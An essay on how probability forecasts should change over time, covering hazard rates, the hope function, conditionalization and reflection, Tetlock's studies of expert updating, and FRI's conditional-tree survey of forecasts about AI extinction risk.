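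The pattern depends on the evidence coming in a particular order. If the woman in the boat could hear from a distance whether the waterfall was big, she would probably be reassured before she reached the place where the sign would be. Carlsmith is unsure how much early evidence there will be about AI, but he objects to people who let such evidence raise their concern but not lower it. He recalls someone who said he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort, which has the same flaw as the reasoning of Spee's judges.

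The predictable rise is also small, at two points for the woman in the boat. If she sees no sign and jumps to 50%, either she has learned something else that surprised her or she never really believed the 8%.

### When nothing happens

As in Chan's example, a forecast can also drift without any news. The writer Scott Alexander was puzzled by a Metaculus forecast that fell almost every day, because a stock that did so for twenty days would look badly priced. In a comment on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, a forum post about his question, a reader described an imaginary market that pays out if a ten-sided die, rolled once a day for ten days, ever comes up zero.

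The market starts at 65%. If no zero comes up, it falls to 61%, 57%, 52%, 47%, 41%, 34%, 27%, 19%, 10% and finally 0%. Each of these prices is right. On the first day, the price has a 10% chance of jumping to 100% and a 90% chance of slipping to 61%, so the expected price is still 65%. The chance of ten falls in a row is 35%. If rises and falls were equally likely each day, that chance would be one in 1,024.

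The post tested about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus for momentum. A rise one day tended to be followed by a fall the next, probably because the forecasts were a little noisy. But the questions with the most predictions showed slight momentum from one day to the next, and none over two days. These results are mildly reassuring about the platform, although a check over one or two days could easily miss forecasters who update months late.

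Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone has a hazard of 10% a year, meaning a 10% chance of arriving in each year if it hasn't arrived before. Her forecast that it will arrive within ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If three years pass without it arriving and she learns nothing else, her forecast for the same deadline should fall to 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, because seven years remain.

If she still says 65%, she has changed her mind about the milestone, because a 65% chance of arrival within seven years requires a hazard of 14% a year. She must have seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 in favor of arrival, just enough to offset the three years without an arrival. Her two forecasts are the same even though she has become considerably more optimistic about the pace of progress.

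| Years left | Forecast if the hazard stays at 10% | Hazard needed to stay at 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 7 | 52% | 14% |
| 5 | 41% | 19% |
| 3 | 27% | 30% |
| 1 | 10% | 65% |

The same belief looks different in the other forms of forecast. If the hazard stays at 10%, her rolling-window forecast for the next ten years is 65% today and still 65% three years from now, because the window moves with her. Her median date stays about six and a half years away, so it moves from mid-2033 at the end of 2026 to mid-2036 at the end of 2029. Readers might think she keeps postponing a failed prediction if they see only her median dates, or that she has stopped paying attention if they see only her rolling-window forecasts.

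### What to compare a new forecast with

It would be fairer to compare each new forecast with what the forecaster should have said if nothing had happened since the last one. This is known as a conditional prediction curve. It gives, for every later date, the probability that follows from today's information plus the fact that the event hasn't happened yet. If the hazard is constant and she says p with n years left, then after k empty years the curve stands at

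1 − (1 − p)^((n − k)/n).

Suppose a forecaster says at the end of 2026 that a milestone has a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2032. If it hasn't arrived a year later, the curve has dropped to about 26%. If she still says 30%, she has moved up about four points relative to the curve, and it makes sense to ask what persuaded her.

For a question of the form "will this happen by that date?", the curve can never rise, but it doesn't have to fall at a steady rate. Suppose the milestone requires a computing center that won't open until 2030. A forecaster then learns nothing from the years before 2030, because the milestone couldn't have arrived in them, so her forecast should stay exactly flat until the center opens. After that, it should fall faster than the formula implies.

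The curve has a different shape for other kinds of question. An election takes place on a known date, so the passing of time is no evidence about the winner, and the curve is flat. For a question about whether one event will happen before another, such as one laboratory reaching a milestone before its rival, the curve can go up or down.

The formula also assumes that she knows the hazard, and for a new technology she usually doesn't. In a 2012 paper that the online text of Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, quotes in a closing note, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon apply this to AI. They treat each year since the Dartmouth conference, which launched the field in 1956, as the toss of a coin with an unknown chance of producing AI. If the chance were 10% a year, 56 years without AI would have had a probability of only 0.3%. If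 it were 1% or less, they would be no surprise. So the empty years are strong evidence against high hazards, but they say little about whether to expect AI in two hundred years or two million. (The two authors offer the model only as a starting point, to be updated on other evidence.)

As years pass without the milestone, forecasts fall faster if the hazard is uncertain. If a forecaster thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 10% or 2% a year, her ten-year forecast is 42%. After three years without the milestone, the probability of the lower hazard rises to 56%, and her forecast for the original deadline drops to 30%. Her rolling-window forecast, which always covers the next ten years, also falls, from 42% to 39%. It would have stayed at 42% if she had been certain of the hazard, so when a rolling-window forecast never changes, other evidence that the milestone is more likely may have offset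 the fall.

### The letter in the desk

In many searches, the hazard, or the chance of success on the next try, rises as the search goes on, even though the chance of ever succeeding falls. Falk and colleagues call these probabilities short-term and long-term hope, and illustrate them with a search for a letter. The letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and if it is there, each drawer is equally likely to hold it. The searcher opens the drawers one at a time and finds nothing.

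The easiest way to solve this is to imagine ten equally likely places for the letter, eight of them desk drawers and two elsewhere. After you open i drawers and find them empty, 10 − i places remain, and 8 − i of them are in the desk. The letter is therefore in the desk with probability (8 − i)/(10 − i) and in the next drawer with probability 1/(10 − i).

| Drawers searched | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
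|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

When someone searches a desk for a letter, each empty drawer makes it more likely that the letter is somewhere else, but also leaves fewer drawers it could be in. Similarly, suppose a milestone has an 80% chance of arriving within eight years, and each of those years is equally likely. If it hasn't arrived after four years, the chance that it will meet the original deadline has fallen to 67%, while the chance that it will arrive in the coming year has risen from 10% to 17%. A forecaster can therefore consistently say that the milestone is more likely than ever to arrive in the next year and less likely than before to meet its deadline.

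The rise depends on never searching the same place twice. Falk and colleagues also consider a drunk man who can't remember which keys he has already tried. If the person looking for the letter is equally forgetful and opens a drawer at random each time, both hopes fall. After seven failures, there is still a 61% chance that the letter is in the desk, but the chance of finding it on the next try has dropped from 10% to about 8%. Which version better fits a research milestone depends on whether failed attempts rule anything out. The hazard should rise if each failure eliminates one of a few possible methods, but probably not if people have no idea how many methods there are.

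Falk and colleagues gave the letter problem, and an equivalent one about waiting for a late bus, to 61 students in Massachusetts. Each student answered one question about total hope and one about hope for the next step. Only 12 of the 61 saw that the first falls and the second rises, and nobody who had to give numbers got them all right. In 43 of the 122 answers, students assumed that total hope never changes, including one who wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!"

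The researchers suspect that these students regarded the 80% as a property of the desk, like its color, rather than a description of what the searcher knows. Some may also have misapplied the rule from statistics class that past coin flips don't affect later ones. When the researchers redrew the problem as a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, 18 of 54 new students solved it completely, but none of the 18 could then solve the bus problem.

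### When a flat forecast wastes information

In those 43 answers, the students kept the forecast flat without a good reason. A forecaster who has stayed at 65% through three years without the milestone should be able to explain what raised the annual hazard from 10% to 14%. If she can't, she probably has no good reason for staying at 65% either.

A forecaster shouldn't hold her estimate down just to stay consistent with an earlier number. By Carlsmith's rule, someone who says one in five million should give at most a one-in-a-million chance to ever reaching 20%. If she now finds herself at 20%, her old number was probably just far too low, and it may never have come with any considered view of how it might change. Carlsmith advises her to say "oops" and move, and he gives the same advice to people who are nearly certain of doom and then see signs of hope.

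Even a forecaster who makes none of these mistakes can ignore useful evidence. If she updates only on the passage of time, following her conditional prediction curve exactly, she may be coherent and calibrated but uninformative, like the forecaster who gave all 200 questions the same 30%. In the opening example, a forecaster at 30% who ignores the new score has an expected squared error of 0.21. By her own probabilities, using the score would have reduced her expected error to 0.18.

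## What expected evidence commits a forecaster to

A forecaster who stays at 30% after a strong result often says she expected it. Carlsmith's GPT-6 example shows why this can be a good reason not to move. The strength of that reason depends on how strongly she expected the result, and a short calculation gives the limit.

### How far an expected signal can move a forecast

Let p be her probability for the milestone, and let q be the probability she gave some signal before it appeared. The milestone and the signal can't be more likely to happen together than the milestone is to happen at all, so the probability of both is at most p. Once she has seen the signal, her probability for the milestone should be the probability of both divided by q. It is therefore at most p/q. (Carlsmith's rule about x-fold increases is the same inequality, solved for the chance of a rise instead of its size.)

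The same argument applies to 1 − p, the probability that the milestone won't arrive, and gives a lower limit of 1 − (1 − p)/q. For a forecaster at 30%, the limits are as follows.

| Probability she gave the signal | Lowest forecast after seeing it | Highest forecast after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 26% | 32% |
| 90% | 22% | 33% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 60% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% |

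If a forecaster gave an event a 95% chance, having expected it almost fully explains why their forecast barely moved when it happened. At 80%, the updated forecast could still fall anywhere within a 25-point range, and at 50%, the earlier expectation explains very little about why the forecast barely moved.

For example, she might put the milestone at 30% and the chance that the signal will appear this year at 80%, and say she will go to 35% if it appears and to 10% if it doesn't. These numbers are coherent, since 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 10 = 30. The 35% is also below the limit of 37.5%, which she could reach only if she thought the milestone impossible without the signal. These forecasts also imply that she thinks the signal is 93% likely if the milestone will meet its deadline and 74% likely if it won't.

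By her own estimates, staying at 30% leaves her five points too low if the signal appears and 20 points too high if it doesn't. This adds 0.0025 to her expected squared error in the first case and 0.04, or sixteen times as much, in the second.

People tend to complain when forecasters don't react to news, because news has a date and a headline. In this case, failing to update after a year in which nothing was published would be the worse mistake. If the forecaster never set a date by which the signal should have appeared, neither she nor her readers may notice that it is overdue.

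A forecaster can also expect each result in a series without expecting all of them to occur. Suppose five such signals are due over the next few years, each as informative as this one and related to the others only through the milestone. The chance that all five appear is only 37%, and if they do, her forecast for the milestone should be 57%. If she instead calls each one expected and stays at 30%, she makes five errors that each look trivial and ends up 27 points too low.

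### Expecting a signal and promising to move on it

"I expected to see it" is a claim about q, the probability of the signal, while "I said it would move me" is a claim about the forecast that should follow the signal, here 35%. People confuse the two, but they commit a forecaster to different things. If she said only that the signal had an 80% chance, her readers know only that her new forecast should lie between 12.5% and 37.5%, so staying at 30% is consistent with what she said. If she also published the 35%, they can ask why she stayed at 30%.

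Sometimes a forecaster has already updated on the evidence that a new study repeats. In a comment thread on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, a reader quotes him on the repeated finding that superforecasters see little risk from AI. Alexander had lowered his own estimate after the first study, and wrote that he was "not going to keep updating on every new study". This is reasonable if the first study left him nearly certain what the next would find.

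### Conditionalization and the bet against breaking it

The forecaster who promised to move to 35% but stayed at 30% broke a rule that philosophers call conditionalization. When a person learns E and nothing else, her new probability for H should equal the probability she previously gave H supposing E. Bayes' theorem doesn't require this, because it relates only the probabilities she holds at one time. Her probabilities could satisfy the theorem on both Monday and Tuesday even if Tuesday's were unrelated to Monday's.

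The best-known argument for the rule is about bets. The philosopher David Lewis devised it, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. In the argument, the forecaster will trade at any price her current probabilities make fair, and a bookmaker knows she will stay at 30% if the signal appears. Today he sells her a $35 ticket that pays $100 if the milestone meets its deadline and is refundable if the signal doesn't appear. He also offers her a small bet that wins her $1 if the signal appears and loses her $4 if it doesn't. This bet is also fair, because she gives the signal an 80% chance of appearing.

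If the signal appears, she values the ticket at $30, and he buys it back for that. She has lost $5 on the ticket and won $1 on the signal. If the signal doesn't appear, he refunds the ticket and she pays him $4. Either way she is $4 poorer, and it makes no difference whether the milestone ever arrives. (In Carlsmith's version of the bet she loses money only if GPT-6 turns out scary smart. The side bet makes the loss certain.)

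The argument works only against a *policy* of breaking one's word, because the bookmaker has to know about it before he offers the ticket. If she sincerely meant 35% and changed her mind later, he could not have planned his profit. The philosopher David Christensen pointed out that a bookmaker can also make a sure profit from a married couple who hold different probabilities, by trading with each of them, yet nobody concludes that one of them must be irrational. So the bets show that the forecaster's earlier and later probabilities conflict, but not which one is wrong.

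Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which he proposed in 1984, concerns how a person should treat her own future opinions. In symbols,

P_now(H | P_later(H) = r) = r.

Under the reflection principle, a forecaster's probability today for a milestone, conditional on her giving it 45% next January, should be 45%. It follows that her probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold in January, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. This is the martingale property. She satisfies reflection automatically if she is sure that she will conditionalize on true evidence and she knows her own probabilities.

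She shouldn't always be sure of that. Christensen imagined a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone who learns that she is about to swallow it has no reason to become more confident now. In William Talbott's more ordinary example, a man eating spaghetti tonight is certain of it, but in a year he will have forgotten the meal and will judge whether he ate it by how often he eats spaghetti. He breaks both rules without doing anything wrong, because forgetting a meal is normal. A long-range forecaster may likewise forget, after three years, why she moved from 20% to 30%, and drift back.

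Frank Arntzenius went further, with an example of a traveler who forgets nothing. A fair coin toss sends her to Shangri-La by a mountain road rather than by sea. She remembers the mountains when she arrives, but she knows that if she had come by sea, the guardians would have replaced her memory of the voyage with a false memory of the mountains. She was certain of her route while she was on the road, but after arriving she can't rule out the sea, so her confidence that she came by the mountains should drop to 50%.

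These cases all involve damaged or doubtful memory, or damaged judgment. A forecaster who appeals to one of them should be able to say which, and the appeal is a weak justification for a recent five-point lapse.

### Good reasons for not moving after all

Conditionalization applies to someone who learns only the signal, but over a year every forecaster learns other things too. A forecaster who said she would move from 30% to 35% if she saw the signal may therefore be right to stay at 30% after seeing it.

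Other news may have offset the signal, and it wouldn't have to be dramatic. To return from 35% to 30%, she needs evidence only about 1.26 times as likely if the milestone will miss its deadline as if it will meet it. If the signal failed to appear and she still says 30%, she needs far stronger evidence to lift her from 10%. That evidence must be nearly four times as likely if the milestone will meet its deadline as if it will miss it. A dated forecast for each event would support her by showing readers that she moved from 30% to 35% and back. An explanation she thought of only after someone asked would support her much less.

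The passage of time can have the same effect. Suppose a forecaster says she would forecast 35% if the signal appeared immediately, with six years left for the milestone to occur. If the signal appears a year later and the milestone still hasn't occurred, a forecast of about 30% is consistent with her earlier statement, assuming a constant hazard. A conditional forecast should therefore state when it assumes the signal will appear.

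The signal may also have been weaker than the one she had in mind. In *Conditional Trees*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) turned experts' warning signs about AI into questions with definite answers. One expert's sign was AI systems that help to develop AI systems, or that start using AI tools to expand their own capabilities. The final question required two of three things to be true in 2026: at least three review articles written solely by AI in journals in the top half by impact factor, at least three apps written solely by AI in commercial use, and a survey in which over 70% of the most-cited mechanical engineering authors said they couldn't do their current research without AI. The articles and the apps could both exist without any AI system having helped to build another, so an expert who had promised to change a forecast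 if the original sign appeared could fairly decline to do so.

She would have a better case if she had written down beforehand which outcomes would fit the wording but not what she meant. FRI's question writers routinely did this, considering obvious false positives and false negatives before settling on a wording.

Or she may have changed her mind about what the signal means. Carlsmith notes that people sometimes react surprisingly little to AI feats they had expected to find frightening. In some cases the feat really was weaker evidence than they had thought, and he gives chess as an example. In others, they had imagined it happening in a stranger world, but their daily lives were much the same when it came. Only a better understanding of the feat is a reason to revise a forecast.

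A forecaster's change of mind about a signal is most convincing if she published the new conditional forecast before the signal arrived. If she revised it afterwards, readers can check whether she also revised her forecast for the case where the signal doesn't arrive. If she now says that the signal means nothing and stays at 30%, she has to give up the 10% she forecast without the signal. If she keeps the 10%, then given the 80% chance she put on the signal, her original forecast should have been 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10, or 26%. She is in effect admitting that her original 30% was four points too high.

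### Reputational bets

Someone who was simply stubborn could give any of these explanations, so it helps to look at how people behave when they have stated the relevant numbers in advance. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He called such statements reputational bets.

*Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* describes studies that followed experts' reactions in real time as events seemed to confirm or refute their conditional forecasts. The experts first said how confident they were in their own reading of a political situation, and how likely various outcomes would be if that reading was right and if a rival reading was right. Once the outcome was known, they rated their confidence again. Their initial answers made it possible to calculate, using Bayes' rule, how far each expert's confidence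 should have moved.

Tetlock sorted his experts into hedgehogs and foxes. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, describes hedgehogs as people who know one big thing and extend it aggressively into every domain. Foxes know many small things, distrust grand ideas and piece together information that sometimes conflicts. The foxes' forecasts were better calibrated and better distinguished events that happened from those that didn't.

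Foxes also updated more than hedgehogs when events surprised them, though not enough. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a longer review of the book, Collins reports that foxes moved about 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule prescribed, and hedgehogs 19%. In some exercises the hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction.

In a hypothetical case, an expert is 70% sure of her reading and thinks a certain outcome is 20% likely if she is right and 60% likely if her rival is. If that outcome occurs, her odds should fall from 70:30 to 70:90, or a probability of about 44%. At the foxes' rate of updating, her probability would fall only to about 55%, and at the hedgehogs' rate, only to 65%.

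Underreacting only to surprises would make a forecaster incoherent. Suppose the forecaster at 30% moves up the full five points when the signal appears, but moves down only 19% of the prescribed 20 points when it doesn't. Her forecast then rises by about three points on average, whatever the truth about the milestone. This is a milder version of the mistake Spee's judges made.

*Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes two excuses Tetlock had catalogued from experts when events went against them. They said that the expected event almost happened, or that it would still happen eventually. A third excuse is bad luck, since improbable things sometimes occur. Tetlock subtitled a 1998 paper "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right".

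Any of these explanations for a missed forecast can be true. If a coup failed because one officer overslept, the person who gave it an 80% chance of success may have understood the country well. But experts who were right should be just as ready to admit that they were almost wrong. "It will happen eventually" is an especially weak defense of a forecast with a fixed deadline, because the forecaster should have lowered the probability as time passed without the event.

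A forecaster who says "I expected it" may also be sincere but wrong, and only a q written down beforehand can settle whether they did. According to a summary of the book by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, foxes are more alert than hedgehogs to the way hindsight distorts people's view of their past performance.

The shortfall of 41% or 81% is harder to interpret than it looks. Tetlock measured each expert against likelihoods that the expert had supplied, perhaps without much thought. Someone who carelessly says that an outcome is three times likelier under a rival's view, when she really thinks it is a bit likelier, will seem to underreact even if she then moves by the right amount. This could explain part of the gap between foxes and hedgehogs, if hedgehogs state bolder likelihoods. It can't explain movement in the wrong direction. (Laboratory experiments avoid the difficulty,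 because the experimenter sets the strength of the signal.)

### Conditional trees

Tetlock's experts forecast events whose outcomes were known soon enough for him to interview the experts afterward. Nobody can wait for the outcome of a forecast about 2100, and most news provides little evidence about it. McCaslin and colleagues, including Tetlock, tried to identify in advance which earlier events should change such a forecast most.

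Between May 2022 and October 2023, researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the probability that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, then named events, usually at three successive dates, that would raise that estimate a lot. The events had to be at least 10% likely, so by the p/q limit the first one on each path could raise the estimate at most tenfold. A chain of such events, with a probability at each branch, is called a conditional tree.

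The interviewers asked how likely extinction would be if the event happened, but not how likely the event was, which they write that they should have asked in retrospect. Without that number, nobody can work out how far a forecast should move if the event doesn't happen. A forecaster at 30% who would go to 35% if the event happened should fall to 10% if it doesn't, provided she had given it an 80% chance. She should fall only to 25% if she had given it a 50% chance, and to 29% if she had given it a 20% chance.

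The team wrote 75 questions from the interviews. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. Thirteen of the questions, chosen partly on those quick answers, went into a longer survey with about 20 minutes for each. This time the team asked for both numbers. Eleven experts who were worried about AI answered some of the same questions.

To rank the questions, the researchers calculated how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction she expects the answer to remove. They measure uncertainty by entropy, H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which behaves much like p(1−p). If the event has probability q, and her forecast would be a if it happens and b if it doesn't, the share is

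[H(p) − q × H(a) − (1 − q) × H(b)] / H(p).

A forecaster at 30% who would move to either 35% or 10% should expect the signal to reduce her uncertainty, measured by entropy, by 4.6%. Measured by p(1−p), the expected reduction would be 4.8%. Although her signal seems modest, it would have ranked second among the 23 questions the superforecasters rated.

| Question | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
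|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2030, experts think extinction-level pathogens are possible and will be fairly cheap to make | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| By 2040, AI matches human intelligence | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| By 2050, developers shut down a costly AI system because it sought power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2070, no AGI exists that also passes tests of alignment (doing what people intend) | 0.4% | 14.7% |

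The superforecasters' top question, which scored 6.3%, was whether AI would unintentionally kill over a million people by 2050 without an effective response. On average, the new questions that resolve in 2030 were nine times as informative to them as popular AI questions that resolve the same year on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. For later dates the ratio was eleven, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Two of the popular questions, about AI-made movies and language models playing chess, scored 0.00%.

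This helps in judging a forecast that hasn't moved. The superforecasters gave AI a 53% chance of matching human intelligence by 2040, and said that on average this would not change their estimate of the risk. If it happens and their estimate stays the same, they will have responded as they said they would. A critic may think it was foolish to expect no change, but that is a disagreement about what the evidence means, not about whether they updated on it.

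The concerned experts also expected to learn much more from later events. On average, they expected each question resolving in 2030 to remove 0.6% of their uncertainty, compared with 5.9% for each one resolving later. So an expert from this group whose estimate barely moves before 2030 is behaving much as the group expected, at least judging by these questions.

Group averages don't show what any one forecaster is committed to, though. The superforecasters gave an average chance of 16% to the 2030 question about people being shut out of money and voting, and said that the event would multiply their risk estimate by an average of 13. No coherent forecaster could hold both views, because an event with a 16% chance can multiply a probability by at most 6.25. The average of 13 came from one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have gone from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That was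 coherent, since his two starting estimates allowed a rise to as much as 20%. The other seven averaged no change.

Even single answers often failed the survey's coherence check at first. The check required the probability of extinction to be greater than the probability of the event times the probability of extinction given the event, which is the p/q limit rearranged. An equivalent error would be to give 30% for the milestone, 80% for the signal and 45% for the milestone given the signal. Those answers imply a 36% chance of both, which is more than the chance of the milestone alone. The software asked for a revision, and the researchers followed up if the second attempt also failed. If skilled forecasters struggle to state coherent conditionals, some apparent failures to update as promised will be due to errors in the original conditional forecasts.

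McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings support only weak conclusions. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant, and there is little evidence on whether conditional forecasts are accurate. The scores also measure how much people say they would change their forecasts, and Tetlock's experts changed theirs less than they had said they would.

The method's more lasting contribution may be the public record of forecasts. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites anyone to forecast the extinction question, four of the most informative indicators, and a conditional pair for each indicator. Metaculus describes a conditional pair as two questions about the same outcome, one supposing that an event happens and the other that it doesn't. In its example, the outcome is a decline at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and the event is that Bing gains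 at least 5% of the search market. If a forecaster also records a probability for the event, readers can calculate how far her forecast of the outcome should move once they know whether the event happened.

To test the trees, McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants again once the 2030 questions resolve and comparing their new estimates of extinction with those the trees predicted. This would be Tetlock's experiment applied to forecasts with a deadline of 2100. They would also need a fresh set of forecasts just before the questions resolve, because estimates can change earlier. When seven of the superforecasters took a second survey in early 2024, two had raised their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, although none of the 2030 questions had resolved. The researchers couldn't tell whether events had changed the two forecasters' minds or the two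 had simply thought harder about the scenarios.

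## How uncertainty about the number of remaining steps changes the probability

When researchers solve one part of a problem, how much a forecast should move depends on how many parts are still unsolved. The milestone has been reached if that was the last part, but the forecast may change very little if nine more remain. A forecaster who treats a milestone as a series of steps can calculate these revisions in advance, even if she isn't sure how many steps there are.

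### Ten steps, or perhaps five or fifteen

Suppose researchers must complete n steps, one after another, before the milestone arrives. They complete λ steps a year on average, and the time they have already spent on a step is no guide to when they will finish it. The number of steps they complete in t years then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of events that happen at random at a steady average rate. The milestone arrives within t years if that number is at least n, so

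P(arrival within t) = 1 − e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(n−1)/(n−1)!].

With ten steps left and an average of one step a year, the expected wait is ten years. The milestone has a 3% chance of arriving within five years and a 93% chance of arriving within fifteen.

Few forecasters could know that exactly ten steps remain. Suppose this one thinks five and fifteen are equally likely. The expected wait is still ten years, but her forecast for each deadline is now the average of the forecasts she would make with five steps left and with fifteen.

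| Deadline | Exactly ten steps | Five or fifteen steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3% | 28% |
| 10 years | 54% | 53% |
| 15 years | 93% | 77% |
| 20 years | 99.5% | 95% |

Uncertainty about the number of steps raises the probability of arrival by an early deadline and lowers it for a late one. With a five-year deadline, the chance rises from 3% to 56% if there are only five steps, but it can fall by at most three percentage points if there are fifteen. With a fifteen-year deadline, the chance can rise by at most seven points, and it falls by 40 points if there are fifteen steps. The uncertainty also increases the standard deviation of the arrival time from 3.2 years to 5.9.

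So two forecasters can agree about the pace of research and the average amount of work left, and still give 3% and 28% for the same deadline. The forecaster at 28% may also need to update when nobody has completed a step. If someone shows convincingly that only five steps are necessary, she should go up to 56%, and if they show that fifteen are, she should drop almost to zero.

### Progress that arrives on time

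Now suppose she knows that five steps remain, that researchers complete an average of one a year, and that the deadline is five years away. She gives the milestone a 56% chance. A year later, researchers have completed one step, as she expected. Four steps and four years remain, and her forecast is 57%.

If researchers had finished that step in half a year, she would have had four and a half years left for the other four steps and would have moved her forecast to 66%. If they had finished no steps in the first year, she would have dropped it to 37%.

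| Steps completed in the first year | Chance | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% |
| One | 37% | 57% |
| Two | 18% | 76% |
| Three or more | 8% | 91% or more |

Her typical (root-mean-square) revision over the year is 18 points, yet there is a 37% chance that her forecast will change by less than one point. If researchers keep completing one step a year, her next three annual forecasts will be 58%, 59% and 63%. Her forecast would then have changed by seven points in four years of steady progress.

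They would see much more movement if she published every day. Her forecast would slide from 56% to 37% during the first year while researchers worked on the step, then jump by almost 20 points when they finished it. An annual forecast hides both changes. (The slide depends on the assumption that steps take very irregular times. If every step took close to a year, eleven months without a result would be no reason for concern.)

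She would find it harder to defend a forecast of 56% after a year in which researchers completed no steps. They would then have four years to complete five steps, and the chance of that is 56% only if their expected pace is 1.25 steps a year. She would need a reason to think the pace had increased by a quarter, and a year without a completed step is evidence against that.

### When the finished step wasn't the last

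Researchers often complete a step that might have been the last, and the milestone doesn't arrive. The forecaster learns that they have one step fewer to go, but she also has to rule out the possibility that this step was enough. Which effect is larger depends on what she believed about the total number of steps.

Suppose she thinks that each completed step has a one-in-five chance of being the last, whatever came before it. The number of steps then has a geometric distribution with a mean of five. When researchers complete a step without reaching the milestone, the distribution of the remaining steps doesn't change. At a known pace of one step a year, this produces a constant hazard of 0.2 a year, as in the earlier example of empty years. Her five-year forecast starts at 63%. After a year without the milestone, her forecast for the original deadline falls to 55%, whether researchers completed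 no steps that year or three. If these are her beliefs, she can ignore all news of intermediate progress.

Suppose instead that she gives a probability of 1/n to the total being at least n. The chance that one step is enough is then 1/2. If it isn't enough, the total must be at least two. The initial chance that the total is exactly two is 1/2 − 1/3, or 1/6, and dividing that by 1/2 gives 1/3. So completing the first step has lowered the chance that the next one is the last from 1/2 to 1/3.

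After k such disappointments, the chance is 1/(k + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that the rule is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then taking the share of successes. The same beliefs fit someone who knows which step researchers are on but has no idea what fraction of the total they have covered, and so considers every fraction equally likely.

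A forecaster with a definite upper limit on the number of steps should react in the opposite way. If she thinks the total is equally likely to be any number from one to ten, each completed step leaves fewer possibilities, just as each searched drawer does in the search for the letter.

| Steps completed without the milestone | Geometric, mean of five | Chance of 1/n that the total is at least n | Any total from one to ten |
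|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 33% | 11% |
| 4 | 20% | 17% | 17% |
| 9 | 20% | 9% | 100% |

Each percentage is the chance that the next step is the last.

Completing a step can lower the probability of reaching the milestone by a given date. Take the forecaster who thinks there are either five steps or fifteen, and gives the milestone a 77% chance within fifteen years. Researchers complete four steps in four years, and her forecast is still 77%. In the fifth year they complete the fifth step, but the milestone doesn't arrive. She now knows that there are fifteen steps, so ten remain for the ten years that are left, and her forecast drops to 54% even though researchers have completed five steps in five years.

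### Learning about the pace as well

So far she has known how quickly researchers complete steps. If she doesn't know this, a quick step is evidence that the next ones will be quick too. That raises her forecast, but learning that the step wasn't the last may lower it.

A gamma distribution is a convenient way to describe uncertainty about a rate, because its two parameters act like a count of completed steps and the time they took. Suppose the forecaster is about as unsure as someone who started with no idea of the pace and then saw researchers complete two steps in four years. Her average estimate is 2/4, or 0.5 steps a year. If researchers then complete another step in half a year, her record becomes three steps in four and a half years, and her estimate rises to 0.67 steps a year.

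Suppose she also gives a probability of 1/n to the total number of steps being at least n. Before the step, she estimated a pace of 0.5 steps a year and a 1/2 chance that the next step would be the last, so her hazard for the milestone was 0.5 × 1/2, or 0.25 a year. After it, her estimates are 0.67 steps a year and a 1/3 chance, so her hazard is 0.67 × 1/3, or 0.22 a year. Her hazard hardly changes because the one-third rise in her estimated pace is roughly offset by the one-third fall in the chance that the next step is the last.

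With these numbers, the two updates cancel exactly, however many steps researchers complete. If they had completed none in that half-year, her estimate of the pace would have fallen to 2/4.5, or 0.44 a year, and the chance that the next step is the last would still have been 1/2, so the hazard would again be 0.22. In general, after k steps in s years, her estimate of the pace is (2 + k)/(4 + s) and the chance that the next step is the last is 1/(2 + k), so the hazard is 1/(4 + s), which doesn't depend on k. Her forecast for a deadline five years from the start falls from 56% to 50% over the half-year only because time has passed without the milestone.

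This exact balance depends on how sure she is of the pace. If her record were 20 steps in 40 years, one quick step would barely change her estimate of the pace, and her hazard would fall from 0.25 to 0.17. If her record were half a step in one year, the same quick step would double her estimate, and her hazard would rise to 0.33. Three forecasters who start with the same hazard can therefore see the same breakthrough and raise it, lower it or barely change it, and all three can be coherent.

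A critic who suspects that the unmoved forecaster is just stubborn can ask her about the *next step*. Before the quick step, she should have given a 36% chance that researchers would complete one within a year, and afterwards she should give 45%. If that forecast hasn't changed either, cancellation doesn't explain why her milestone forecast stayed the same.

### Steps that can fail for good

The steps discussed so far all succeed eventually, but a legislature may reject a treaty, or a line of research may lead nowhere. Suppose five steps remain, each with an 80% chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, and that a single failure ends the project. The chance of reaching the milestone is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

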